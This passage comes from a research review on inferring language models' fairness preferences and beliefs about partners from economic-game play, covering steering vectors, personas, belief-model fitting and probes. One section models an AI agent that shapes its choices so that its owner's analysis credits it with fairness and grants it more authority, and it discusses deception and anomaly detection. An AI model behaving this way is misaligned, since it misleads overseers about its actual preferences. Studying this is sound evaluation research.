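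Affonso suggests that Claude Opus 4.6 may value cooperation for its own sake. The figures also fit a simpler explanation, that the model copies its partner's last move and ignores the approaching end of the game. If it cooperates 93 per cent of the time after its partner cooperates and 4.5 per cent after its partner defects, it will cooperate about 57 per cent of the time in any round where about 59 per cent of its partners cooperated in the round before. Distinguishing a guilt weight from this habit would require changing the payoffs, for example so that cooperating left the model far behind its partner.

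### Looking for the weight inside the model

A fitted g would be more convincing if it corresponded to something in the network. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of generosity in Llama 3.1 (8B), the same model that Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned. In a dictator game, the model gave away 46.4 per cent of its money with no persona, 49.1 per cent when the prompt called it a generous decision maker, and 22.1 per cent when the prompt called it a selfish one.

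The researchers recorded the network's internal activity under the two personas. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break this activity into simpler features, many with a recognisable meaning. They kept features that differed between the personas in the same direction across nine versions of the prompt, and selected the 2,048 with the largest differences, about one in every 4,000. Some of these features made words such as "split" and "equal" more likely, and others favoured words such as "zero" and "minimal".

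Zhang and colleagues tested whether the features affect the choice by copying the features' activity from a run with one persona into a run with the other. The largest effect came from 328 features that are more active in multi-step reasoning tasks than in quick judgments. Setting these features to their values from the selfish run while the model had the generous prompt lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, out of a 27-point difference between the personas. Doing the same with a random set of the same size, drawn from the remaining features, lowered it by 0.6 points.

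The team then combined the differences into a steering vector, a fixed pattern they could add to the network's activity without any persona in the prompt. In a trust game, the model normally invested 16.4 per cent of its endowment. Adding the vector raised this share to 43.2 per cent, and subtracting the vector lowered it to 2.8 per cent. The vector had almost no effect on the model's answers to three numerical puzzles, so it does not simply make the model give larger numbers.

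This is strong evidence that the features help cause generous choices, but they do not behave like a guilt weight. In the ultimatum game, adding the vector raised both the proposer's offers and the lowest offer the responder would accept. Guilt applies only to a player who is ahead, and a responder who accepts less than half is behind, so a higher guilt weight should not make her more demanding. The vector may represent something broader, such as a preference for even splits.

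The model's ordinary choices do not fit a single g either. Llama gave away 46 per cent in a dictator game, which implies a guilt weight of about one half or more. In a trust game where the trustee starts with nothing, an investor with that weight would send at least a quarter of his money even if he expected none of it back, because sending a quarter would leave the two players with equal amounts. Llama sent only 16.4 per cent. No belief about the trustee can reconcile the two results unless she started with money of her own.

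A more direct test would be to fit g in several games at each strength of the steering vector. If the vector controls a guilt weight, the same strength should give about the same estimate of g in every game.

### Does g belong to the model, the prompt or the persona?

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) provides the most informative evidence. It tested Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8 in three games of up to five rounds, with 500 scenarios for each. Depending on the game, players contributed to a common fund, paid to avert a shared loss, or drew on a shared resource that could run out. The partner followed a fixed rule, which was stated in the prompt. This removes most of the difficulty in telling the model's preferences from its beliefs about the partner, as long as the model takes the rule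 into account.

The researchers estimated preferences together with several ways in which a model might choose badly, including short-sightedness, random lapses and a tendency to repeat its last action. Their utility function has an equity weight, which penalises any gap between the players, and an altruism weight a, which divides the model's concern for money between its own payoff X and the partner's payoff Y:

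(1 − a)X + aY = X − a(X − Y)

The right-hand side shows that altruism works just like a guilt weight of g = a when a player is ahead. When the player is behind, it works like a negative envy weight, because an altruistic player is glad to see the partner do well.

Abels and colleagues first tested the models without any persona. In one-off choices about dividing money and helping the environment, altruism was about one half and the equity weight was close to zero, roughly equivalent to g = 0.5. In the three games, altruism and the equity weight were both close to zero, and so was the equivalent g. The same model therefore seemed to value its partner's money as much as its own in one kind of task and hardly at all in the other. The models' behavior differed as well as the fitted values. In the final rounds of the games, where planning ahead no longer matters, all three models earned more for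 themselves than their one-off choices predicted.

One possible reason is that a prompt that states the partner's rule makes the partner look like a machine, and a model may have learned that people care less about being fair to machines. Another is that a game with a stated payoff rule resembles a problem where the goal is to maximize a score. Either would fit Cook and colleagues' finding that hiding the social context made models more selfish.

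The near-zero equity weight in one-off choices also differs from the strong dislike of inequality that Cook and colleagues estimated. The studies used different language models, but their different formulas may also contribute to the gap. If every division of a sum has the same total, a player who values both payoffs equally has no preference among the divisions. If a model with those preferences chooses an even split by default, it would look inequality-averse under a formula that has no term for altruism.

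Personas had a much larger effect. Abels and colleagues wrote 24 of them, each describing what the agent should care about. On their scale, an equity weight of 1 means the agent cares only about closing the gap between the players, and −1 means it cares only about widening it. Personas written to produce these extremes gave average estimates of 0.98 and −0.99 in the games. In Cook and colleagues' experiments, personas affected the models less than rewording the task did, perhaps because those personas were less explicit about what to value.

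On this evidence, g depends on the combination of model, instructions and kind of task. The model matters, since Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano behaved very differently in the same games, but a sentence in the prompt can override its default. The value of g is somewhat stable when the combination stays the same. Estimates that Abels and colleagues made in one game helped to predict choices in the other two, whereas estimates from one-off choices often predicted the games poorly.

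An owner who wants to know how an agent will treat a partner should therefore estimate g with the instructions the agent will have, in a task like the one it will do, and repeat the test whenever the model changes. An outsider dealing with the agent usually cannot see its instructions, and the g they estimate reflects those instructions as much as the developer's training. The estimate is also an imperfect guide to what the owner wanted. When Abels and colleagues wrote personas with a moderate taste for inequality, a weight of −0.5, the models played as if the weight were −0.27.

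## Can a language model's beliefs about its partner be read from its play?

Abels and colleagues told their language models what rule the partner would follow, so the researchers did not have to infer what the models expected. An agent that bargains for its owner usually has to work out what the other side is like. Two studies from 2026 examine how well language models do this, and they appear to disagree. The first fits models of belief to recorded choices and concludes that GPT-5 is better than people at judging how deeply an opponent reasons. The second compares GPT-5.4's reports of its opponent's beliefs with the truth and finds them less accurate than a constant guess. Both use competitive games, and neither includes equity preferences.

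### Fitting belief models to 2,099 agents

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, tested 251 people and 2,099 agents, each a separate run of a language model. Their first game was the inspection game. In each of 150 rounds, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk, and at the same time an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does better by working if the employer inspects and by shirking otherwise. People and language models always played the employee, against an algorithm that adapted to their choices.

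The researchers compared four accounts of how the employee chooses:

- **Fixed rate:** she works with the same probability in every round and learns nothing.
- **Reinforcement learning:** she values each action by what it has earned her and ignores the employer.
- **Fictitious play:** she estimates the chance that the employer won't inspect, and adjusts it after each of his choices.
- **Influence play:** she also considers how the employer will react to her own last choice. If she has just worked, he will expect more work and inspect less.

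Only the last account, influence play, includes a nested belief. Suppose the employee thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of no inspection. She works, and the employer does not inspect. With a learning rate of 0.3, fictitious play raises her estimate of the chance of no inspection to 65 per cent. Influence play adds the gap between what she did and what the employer expected, multiplied by an influence weight. Under the formula, her initial estimate of 50 per cent implies that the employer gave her a 20 per cent chance of working. The gap is 80 points, so an influence weight of 0.1 raises her estimate by another 8 points, to 73 per cent.

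Sohail and colleagues fitted the accounts with a hierarchical Bayesian method, which estimates each player's settings together with the distribution of those settings across the group. They chose the account that should best predict choices left out of the fit. They then simulated new games with that account and checked whether these matched the observed games in how often players worked, how often they switched actions, and how much they earned.

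Three of the language models also played with a prompt that asked them to predict the employer's choice before making their own:

| Player | Average payoff per round | Best account | Statistics reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | about 27 | Influence play | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Influence play | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | Reinforcement learning | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-4.1, prediction first | 27.8 | Influence play | 3 of 3 |
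| DeepSeek | 18.0 | Reinforcement learning | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek, prediction first | 25.1 | Fictitious play | 2 of 3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | Fixed rate | not tested |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, prediction first | 22.4 | Influence play | 2 of 3 |

Asking for a prediction raised the payoff of all three models and changed which account fitted best. Part of that change may come directly from the prompt, because a model that has to predict the employer's move and then respond to it is following the procedure that fictitious play and influence play describe. The account with nested beliefs fitted Gemini's choices best even though Gemini's predictions were significantly worse than chance.

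The two reinforcement-learning labels mean very little. With the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek shirked in 99 per cent of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 95 per cent, but agents simulated from the fitted accounts worked in more than half. Both models shirked habitually, and nothing in their play suggests that they were learning from rewards.

The account that fits best may still predict individual choices poorly. Based on the published scores, the influence-play account gave each of GPT-5's choices a typical probability of about 0.57, compared with 0.53 for the fixed-rate account and 0.5 for a coin toss. For people, both accounts give about 0.54. Some of this unpredictability is expected, because a good player in this game tries to be unpredictable.

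The number of agents also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Fifty runs of one model with one prompt are closer to fifty games by one player than to fifty players, and the fitted settings hardly varied within each group. People with a higher influence weight switched more and earned more, which suggests that the weight describes something real. Sohail and colleagues could not show this for the language models because the agents were too alike.

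### Adapting to deeper opponents

The second game was rock-paper-scissors, with 40 rounds against each of three programs. The level-0 program tends to repeat the moves it has made most often. The level-1 program plays the move that would beat a level-0 opponent, and the level-2 program plays the move that would beat a level-1 opponent. A player therefore does best by reasoning one level deeper than the program. People played all three programs, but each language-model agent played only one, and the researchers combined three runs into one "participant" for the fitting. They also renamed the moves J, Q and Z, because language models favour some of the usual names.

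The candidate accounts ranged from reward learning to reasoning about the opponent's level of reasoning. In CHASE, an account of the second kind, a player assigns a probability to each level the opponent might have, updates these probabilities after every round and responds to the resulting prediction. CHASE best fitted the play of people and DeepSeek. ToMk, a similar account with a simpler rule for adjusting confidence in each level, best fitted GPT-5's play. When DeepSeek had to predict first, the best-fitting account changed from CHASE to fictitious play, which is less sophisticated, and DeepSeek's overall payoff did not change significantly.

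GPT-5 earned more than people and DeepSeek did against every program. It was also the only player whose payoff rose as the program reasoned more deeply, by 0.057 points a round for each level, while people's fell by 0.032 and DeepSeek's by 0.233. To see whether GPT-5 was adapting, the researchers used CHASE to calculate what it would have believed about the program in each round. They excluded the 45 per cent of rounds in which no level had a probability above one half. In the rest, GPT-5 was most often exactly one level above its opponent, whichever program it faced. People were clearly one level above only against the simplest program.

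The payoffs are strong evidence that GPT-5 adapted, but the calculated beliefs are weaker evidence of how. They were calculated from the moves by assuming that GPT-5 reasons as CHASE describes, and CHASE was not the best account of GPT-5. Agents whose calculated beliefs were more often right did not score significantly higher. GPT-5 also had a written list of the last ten rounds, while people had to remember them.

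### Could the fit have recovered the wrong model?

These conclusions depend on both parameter recovery and model recovery. Model recovery means simulating players from each account and checking that the comparison picks the account that produced them. The main text reports good to excellent parameter recovery for the winning accounts in rock-paper-scissors, but it gives no parameter recovery results for the inspection game. It also gives no model recovery results for either game, so readers can't tell from it how often the comparison would mistake a fictitious player for an influence player, for example.

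Model recovery would also miss any explanation that is not among the candidates. For example, an employee who dislikes repeating herself works less often after working and more often after shirking. Influence play is the only one of the four accounts that predicts the same pattern, because after working she expects fewer inspections. GPT-5 worked in 34 per cent of rounds and switched 53 per cent of the time, whereas independent choices at that rate would have made it switch about 45 per cent of the time. GPT-4.1 with the prediction prompt switched 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for independent choices. A habit of alternating could therefore explain some of the advantage of influence play, and it is simple enough to belong in the comparison.

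### Opponents whose beliefs are known

In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) program the opponents themselves, so they don't have to guess what an opponent believes. The game is repeated hide-and-seek, and each player picks one of two actions. The seeker wins a point if the actions match and loses one if they differ, and the hider's payoffs are the reverse. Some opponents follow simple rules, such as repeating a move after a win and switching after a loss. Others have explicit beliefs. A level-0 program learns the player's habits, and higher-level programs model a lower-level learner. For these programs, the researchers can read the prediction of the player's move and the program's own action probabilities in every round.

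The researchers could therefore test separately whether a language model plays well, predicts the opponent's next action and knows what the opponent believes. They found that a model's play could improve without its predictions or its reports of the opponent's belief being accurate. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on examples of the best action. Against the level-2 program, its payoff as seeker rose from −13.5 to +2.3 points per 50-round match. A second version, which also learned to write out its prediction, played better than before too. But on recorded games, the average squared error of this version's predictions was 0.131, compared with 0.052 for always answering 50 per cent. Its reports of the opponent's belief were also less accurate than a constant answer.

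GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, had the same difficulty. It read the records of 24 ten-round matches without being told what kind of opponent it faced, and estimated the probability that the opponent gave to its next action. Its average squared error was 0.027, compared with 0.013 for always guessing 0.5. These correspond to typical errors of about 16 and 11 percentage points.

A constant guess of 0.5 is hard to beat here because the opponents' beliefs were rarely far from 0.5. If the true belief is 0.6, a report of 0.8 has four times the squared error of a guess of 0.5, even though the report is on the correct side of 0.5. The best choice depends only on which side the belief is on, since in both roles the best action is the one the opponent doesn't expect.

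The researchers therefore also looked at GPT-5.4's choices. On 54 decisions from six matches, they gave it either its own earlier estimate of the opponent's belief or the correct value:

| | With its own estimate | With the correct belief |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error in predicting the opponent's action | 0.043 | 0.015 |
| Chose the best action | 67% | 96% |

Correct beliefs also led to better choices than beliefs taken from other matches, so the improvement came from what the belief said, not just from having a number in the prompt. GPT-5.4 can evidently use a correct belief, but this takes only one step of reasoning, so the result is not evidence that it can reason through several layers.

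In another test, researchers gave GPT-5.4 the opponent's exact rules, and it calculated the opponent's action probabilities to within 0.001 in 52 of 54 cases. It could do the nested calculation, so its difficulty seems to lie in working out what kind of opponent it faces from the record of earlier rounds. That record did contain useful information, since a predictor that saw the same rounds had a squared error of 0.019 for the opponent's next action, compared with 0.059 for GPT-5.4. However, the predictor had been trained on these kinds of opponents.

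The test of supplied beliefs is small, and it measures single choices in recorded games rather than success in live play. The study also suggests that a prediction-first prompt may not help in general. In live games against the level-2 program, asking GPT-5.4 for the opponent's strategy and next move raised its payoff by 9 points a match when it was the hider but had no clear effect when it was the seeker. With a similar format, Qwen2.5-32B did about 27 points worse as seeker and 32 points worse as hider against the win-stay, lose-shift opponent.

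### How both studies can be right

Sohail and colleagues ask which formula best predicts the moves, while Xie and colleagues ask whether the model knows a particular quantity. A formula can predict moves well even if the player never calculates anything like it. In hide-and-seek, a player's best response is the same whether it thinks there is a 51 per cent or a 90 per cent chance that the other player will take a particular action.

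In the inspection game, fictitious play carries its estimate forward through all 150 rounds, but the language models saw only the last ten rounds each time they chose. The models therefore cannot have been using the formula as written. The formula could still fit their choices well, because with a learning rate of 0.3, all the rounds before the last ten together have only about 3 per cent of the weight.

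Xie and colleagues make this point about fits such as Sohail and colleagues', but it also limits their own result. GPT-5.4's reported belief may be a poor guide to what drives its choices, just as OLMo's forecasts did not account for how much it sent in the trust game. So an inaccurate report does not prove that the model has no useful information about its opponent. But the large improvement when the model was given a belief suggests that it was not using such information well.

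The studies also tested different versions of GPT in different games, so neither replicates the other. To compare them directly, researchers could fit belief models like CHASE to games against Xie and colleagues' opponents, then check the inferred beliefs against the true ones. Until then, an observer can use a fitted belief to predict an agent's moves against similar opponents, but has little reason to rely on it when the opponent changes.

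### Do small models hold one fixed level?

Smaller models appear less flexible than GPT-5. In the working draft *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) studied Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and concluded that each model retrieves a level of reasoning it associates with a type of game and keeps that level throughout.

Most of the evidence comes from a public goods game. Four players each receive 20 tokens a round, and every token a player puts into a common pot returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four. Over ten rounds, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' average contributions rose slightly at every model size. The largest model gave more when the game had no fixed end, but at all but one temperature setting it still contributed in a round that the prompt identified as the last. Ou and colleagues also saw neither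 ChatGPT-4 nor Bard adapt to its partner in either version of their repeated trust game.

Steady contributions do not show that a model fails to update its beliefs, because each model played with copies of itself that also kept contributing, which gave it little reason to update. Equity preferences could also explain why models contributed in the last round. If the others contribute and a player holds back one token, the player gains 0.6 and each of the others loses 0.4, so the player moves one token further ahead of them. If guilt depends on the average lead over the others, a player with g of at least 0.6 would keep contributing to the end, even if it knew which round was last.

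Teo did find that models could respond to the other players' contributions when a prompt stated them. For each extra token the others gave on average, the largest model gave 0.47 to 0.70 more tokens, depending on temperature, which is close to the human range. Smaller models responded less.

The draft's other game shows how much an inferred level depends on the observer's assumptions. Players choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Teo takes 50 as the level-0 guess, so a level-1 player chooses about 33. The largest model chose 44.44 at every temperature, which is less than one step from 50. But 44.44 is two-thirds of two-thirds of 100, so an observer who started from 100 would count two steps.

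Teo acknowledges that one model family and two games are a narrow basis for a general claim. Stronger models can behave differently. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, never cooperated in the last round of Affonso's repeated prisoner's dilemma.

### Moves the model never made

Every method that infers beliefs from choices assumes that the agent made those choices. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, found that this assumption was false for part of their data. They recorded 1,855 games among seven models, with a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer. Some models used all their tokens on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, and the software silently filled in a fixed move.

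Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew findings from three games in which the software had substituted a move when a model failed to answer. In a bluffing game, 99.5 per cent of the moves recorded for the model Kimi K2 were substitutes. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Kimi K2 gave an empty answer in 78 per cent of rounds, and the software counted each one as defection. The researchers had fitted a choice precision of 1.10 to the result, but that number described the software. In an auction, the substitute was the theoretically ideal bid, so a model that often failed to answer seemed to be bidding perfectly. Sohail and colleagues guarded against a related problem by forcing every reply into a format that allowed only legal moves.

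Among the valid answers, a single fixed bluffing rate for each model predicted new choices at least as well as every strategic account the researchers tried, including softmax-based ones. GPT-4o mini's rate also depended heavily on how the prompt described the game. It bluffed 8 per cent of the time with the original narrative and at least 65 per cent with two drier descriptions of the same incentives. Claude Haiku bluffed 58 or 59 per cent of the time with all three. An observer who attributed GPT-4o mini's bluffing to its view of the opponent would infer very different beliefs depending on the prompt.

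### Do stated beliefs match play?

Stated beliefs have helped researchers separate preferences from expectations in people, but they are useful only if they are connected to the choice. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) describes a way to check this for language models. It counts an action as consistent with the model's stated belief if no other action would earn more given that belief. If the model mentions several possibilities, the scoring converts its words for how likely they are into weights. To work in the trust game, the check would need an equity term, because a player with a high guilt weight may knowingly give up money.

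A model can respond consistently to its own forecasts even when they are inaccurate. In one of Xie and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 chose the best response to its own forecast in all 54 decisions in each of three answer formats, though its forecasts were often poor. Qwen2.5-7B was inconsistent before training. When asked for the best action, it gave one that fitted its own prediction in 959 of 1,000 decisions as hider, but in only 394 of 1,000 as seeker. In both roles it usually named the opposite of the action it had predicted, which is the right response only for a hider.

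Two studies apply such tests to the trust game. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) compares agents' forecasts of their own actions with their choices over several rounds against trustees of fixed types. It also gives some agents beliefs that differ from the ones they stated. If an agent told to expect generous trustees does not invest more, the belief in its prompt is probably not driving its choices.

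*Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) estimates what a model expects of trustees by repeatedly feeding the model's answers back to it as new examples, so that the answers come to reflect its own expectations. It then tests whether these expectations predict how much the model returns when it plays the trustee. But a trustee's returns also depend on its guilt weight, so a successful prediction could reflect the model's preference as well as its belief about others.

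Some agents write down their beliefs without being asked for a number. In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) had three Claude agents play 100 hands of poker at a time and let some of them keep notes between hands. These agents wrote increasingly elaborate descriptions of their opponents, including what the opponents thought of them. Agents without notes showed no sign of such reasoning, but they also had nowhere to record it. The researchers compared 56 of the descriptions with actual play and found that 55 per cent were right about the direction in which the opponent differed from the others, which is not significantly better than chance. Stronger descriptions tended to be of opponents who differed more. All the players were copies of one model, so there may have been few differences to notice. Language models also graded the notes for depth, but those grades measure how sophisticated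 the text looks, not whether it is correct.

### Looking for the partner's beliefs inside the network

An observer with access to a model's weights can look for beliefs in its internal activity. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from that activity. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhu and colleagues (2024), who gave two 7-billion-parameter models stories in which a character has a false belief. Probes could distinguish what the character believed from what the reader knew. Pushing the models' activity along the directions the probes had found changed the models' answers, even on tasks the probes had not been trained on, which suggests that the models use this information. Later work by Bortoletto and colleagues found that the representation of the character's belief was much less stable than that of the reader's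 knowledge, and that it shifted with prompt changes that should not matter.

Other researchers have tried to improve or locate these representations. Chulo and Joshi (2025), in *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, steered the internal activity of Gemma-3-4B and raised its accuracy on questions about characters' beliefs from 32.5 to 46.7 per cent. The steering also increased activity linked to perceiving emotion and reduced activity linked to analytical thinking, so it changed more than one belief. *CoSToM* (2026) copies activity from a model reading a dialogue into a second copy of the model, then asks that copy what the speakers believe, want and intend. If the second copy can answer, the copied activity contained the information, although the original model may not have used it.

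In a repeated game, unlike in stories about characters, the model has to learn about a partner who reacts to it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) comes closer to this setting by probing for an opponent's strategy after up to 30 rounds of a game with random payoffs. The researchers generate the strategy, so they can check the probe's output against it. The paper attributes poor play to broken links between a model's observations, beliefs and actions.

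*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) shows when a model's belief about its opponent affects its play. The researchers probed a model's reasoning as it played against opponents with different strategies. Against tit for tat, the model misidentified its opponent at the end of almost half of the rounds. When it identified the opponent correctly, it learned to cooperate. Against an opponent that moved at random, the probe detected a correct identification only 26 per cent of the time, yet the model chose the best action with a probability of 0.87. The best action was to defect, which the model preferred anyway when it was unsure, so an observer could not have told from its moves alone whether it had recognised the random player.

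### Equity and beliefs in one fit

Neither of the two main studies could have measured an equity preference from these games without further assumptions. In hide-and-seek, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1. With Fehr and Schmidt's weights, winning is worth 1 − 2g and losing is worth −1 − 2e. If a player thinks that an action will win with probability p, and that the other action will win with probability 1 − p, then

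log-odds of choosing the action = 2λ(1 − g + e)(2p − 1)

Even if the observer knows p, they can infer only the product λ(1 − g + e) from the choices. A player with g = 0.4, no envy and λ = 1 behaves exactly like a selfish player with λ = 0.6. In rock-paper-scissors, envy can similarly be mistaken for loss aversion, because a player is behind only when it loses. An envy weight of 0.25 makes a loss count one and a half times as much, and CHASE's setting for loss aversion can have the same effect.

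No study found by December 2026 jointly fits an equity preference and nested beliefs about the partner to a language model's choices. The closest, by Abels and colleagues, paired the model with partners that followed varied rules, such as copying its last action or punishing and then forgiving it, but the prompt disclosed each rule, so there was no belief about the partner to infer. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* collects both choices and stated beliefs in trust and ultimatum games, but each prompt starts afresh, so the model cannot learn about a partner.

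In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) simulated 2,700 ultimatum games. They prompted each agent to be greedy, fair or selfless, and specified whether it should think about its own intentions, the other player's or both. They did not have to infer these properties from the offers, but the games could still be used to test a method that infers both together, since the researchers know what they told each agent. However, the greedy and selfless agents often fell short of the behaviour expected of them, so the instruction is not a reliable record of the preference an observer should infer.

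## What if the agent wants to hide its preferences?

A trustee who coaxes the investor is trying to change the investor's beliefs, and the observer's model can allow for this because the investor is a player in the game. The observer is not a player, so the model assumes that the agent chooses as if nobody would analyse its choices afterwards. This assumption is less reasonable for an AI agent whose owner will use the estimated guilt weight, g, to decide how much authority to give it. An agent that expects this analysis and cares about the result may choose differently.

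One way to represent such an agent is to add a term to what it maximises:

total value = utility from the game + V × Pr(observer concludes that g = 1)

V is the value to the agent of a favourable conclusion, in the units of the game. Suppose a trustee holds 60 units in round ten, the last round, and the observer ignores V. The trustee no longer has a reason to coax the investor, but its choice still affects the observer's conclusion. If the trustee splits the units evenly, the observer puts a probability of 0.93 on g = 1. If it keeps everything, that probability is near zero. Splitting lowers the utility of a trustee with g = 0.4 by only 6 units, so that trustee gains from splitting if V is above about 6.5. A trustee with g = 0 loses 30 units, so V has to be above about 32. Beyond that point, trustees split evenly whatever their guilt weight, and the choice carries no information about g,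 but the observer still puts a probability of 0.93 on g = 1.

The observer can include V in the model, along with the agent's idea of how the observer draws conclusions. This makes the observer another player, reasoning one level above the agent, but the agent may reason more deeply than the observer assumes. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) studies this contest over evolutionary time, where preferences evolve alongside the ability to detect other players' preferences and to misrepresent one's own.

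### A buyer whose choices set the price

*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a small game in which one player profits from inferring what the other wants. A buyer first walks to either an apple or an orange and eats it, earning the fruit's value to her minus the distance walked. The seller sees her choice and knows both distances, but doesn't know how much she values each fruit. He then sets a price for each fruit, and she buys one.

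The two values add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices. A single number, the apple's value, therefore describes her preferences, and the seller starts by treating every number from 0 to 10 as equally likely. The players use the interactive POMDP, with levels that alternate between buyer and seller:

| Level | Player | How the player chooses |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Buyer | Takes the better option at each stage and ignores the seller |
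| 0 | Seller | Infers her values as if she were at level −1, then sets prices |
| 1 | Buyer | Makes her first choice with the level-0 seller's prices in mind |
| 2 | Seller | Infers her values as if she were at level 1 |
| 3 | Buyer | Plans around the level-2 seller |

A level −1 buyer's first choice reveals a lot about her preferences. If she walks 8 steps to the apple when the orange is only 2 steps away, the apple is probably worth at least 8 to her, so the level-0 seller charges just under 8 for it.

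Suppose instead that the apple is 1 step away and the orange 9, and that she values the orange at 9.5 and the apple at 0.5. Ignoring random errors, walking to the orange earns her 0.5. The seller concludes that the orange is worth at least 9 to her and charges about 9, so she buys it and gains another 0.5, for a total of 1. If she eats the apple first, she loses 0.5. The seller infers only that the apple is probably worth more than 1 and sets both prices near 5. She buys the orange for a gain of 4.5 and finishes with 4.

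Alon and colleagues found that a level-1 buyer picks the apple if it is within about 2 steps, regardless of what she prefers. She hides her preference only because the seller would use it against her. Some earlier researchers rewarded their agents for secrecy, but Alon and colleagues did not. If the buyer and seller had the same interests, she would have no reason to hide her preference, however deeply they reasoned.

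### Measuring what a choice gives away

To measure how much the first choice reveals, Alon and colleagues use mutual information:

I(r; a) = H(a) − H(a | r)

Here r is the apple's value to the buyer and a is her choice. The entropy H(a) measures how uncertain her choice is when r is unknown, and H(a | r) is the average uncertainty that remains once r is known. A choice between two options can carry at most 1 bit of information.

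A level −1 buyer who never makes errors picks the apple for half the possible values of r when the fruits are equally far away, so her choice gives one bit of information about r. When the apple is 1 step away, she picks it for nine-tenths of the values, and her choice gives 0.47 bits. A level 1 buyer always picks the apple at that distance, so her choice gives no information about r.

At other distances, the level-1 buyer misleads the seller more than she withholds information from him. When the apple is 7 steps away, a level −1 buyer prefers to pick it if it is worth more than 7 to her, but a level-1 buyer prefers to pick it only if it is worth more than about 7.5. Without errors, this shift lowers the information in her choice only from 0.88 to 0.81 bits. However, a buyer who values the apple at 7.2 now picks the orange, so the level-0 seller wrongly concludes that the apple is worth less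 than 7 to her and offers it at a lower price.

The level-2 seller expects these tactics. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far a choice moves his beliefs, and is zero when the posterior equals the prior. If an error-free buyer picks an apple 1 step away, the level-0 seller rules out the lowest tenth of the possible values, a change of 0.15 bits. The level-2 seller expects every buyer to make that choice, so he does not change his beliefs and prices the fruits equally. But if she picks the apple when it is the more distant fruit, he treats this as very strong evidence that she likes apples, since a level-1 buyer would otherwise have pretended to prefer the orange.

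A level-3 buyer gains little from knowing all this. She behaves much like a level-1 buyer and can get away with small deceptions mainly when the fruits are about equally far away, so the advantage of deeper reasoning soon levels off in this game. The seller's caution can also hurt him, because a level-2 seller who meets an honest buyer discards information he could have used. Alon and colleagues cite their own work on a repeated game in which agents that overestimated their partners' depth of reasoning stopped trusting each other and earned less.

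### More evidence for the wrong answer

Suppose the buyer who loves oranges, and values the apple at only 0.5, plays three separate games against new sellers. The apple is 1 step away each time, and she picks it each time. An observer sees all three choices and assumes that she is at level −1, with a choice precision of 2. Under that assumption, a buyer with her true preferences would pick the apple 12 per cent of the time, while one who values both fruits at 5 would pick it almost every time. Each choice therefore favours the wrong preferences by about 8 to 1, and the three together favour them by about 590 to 1.

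More games would only make this observer more certain. An observer who assumes a level-1 buyer gives the choice the same probability under both descriptions, and so stays at even odds. This second observer hasn't learned her preference either, but reports the right amount of uncertainty.

The level-0 observer's estimate would also pass the usual checks. The assumed model gives the recorded choices a probability close to 1, and a parameter recovery test with simulated level −1 buyers would show no problem.

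### Noticing a deeper partner without understanding it

No finite level of reasoning protects a player against every partner, because a player at level k has no model of anyone who reasons at level k or above. In *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) propose a partial remedy, the aleph-IPOMDP. A player who cannot work out what a higher-level partner is doing can still notice that the partner's behaviour is improbable under every model the player has.

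The main example is a 12-round ultimatum game in which a sender offers a receiver a share of 1 unit, in steps of a tenth. The level-0 receiver considers three possible types of sender, one who picks offers at random and two self-interested ones who start low and may raise their offers after a refusal. A level-1 sender exploits this by pretending to be the random one, opening with a fairly high offer and then offering much less. The receiver sees no point in refusing, because refusals cannot influence a random sender. The level-1 sender kept between 40 and 70 per cent more than the receiver expected.

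A receiver that uses Bayes' rule can still be fooled, because the rule only compares the hypotheses the receiver already has. A random sender is as likely to make one particular sequence of eleven low offers as any other sequence of eleven, so the run does not look suspicious. But the chance that a random sender's next eleven offers would all be 0.2 or less is about one in 1.6 million. The receiver could notice how unlikely such a run is without knowing what kind of sender it faces.

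The aleph-IPOMDP adds two checks. It compares the partner's moves with moves simulated from each known type, and it compares the player's total reward with the range that each type would produce. If a type fails either check, the player rules it out for the rest of the game. Once no types remain, the player stops relying on its beliefs and switches to a defensive policy. In the ultimatum game, it refuses every further offer, which hurts both players. A level-1 sender foresees the refusal, so it has a reason to offer more. In simulations with one pair of settings, the ratio of the sender's total earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40 per cent.

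The second game is zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss. The players do not see their payoffs until the end, and only one of them may know which of two payoff tables applies. Without the checks, a level-2 player saw through a level-1 player's bluff and won 2 points a round. With them, the level-1 player noticed that its opponent's moves did not fit any of its models. It switched to the option whose worst possible outcome was least bad, and both players then scored zero.

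### What a false alarm costs

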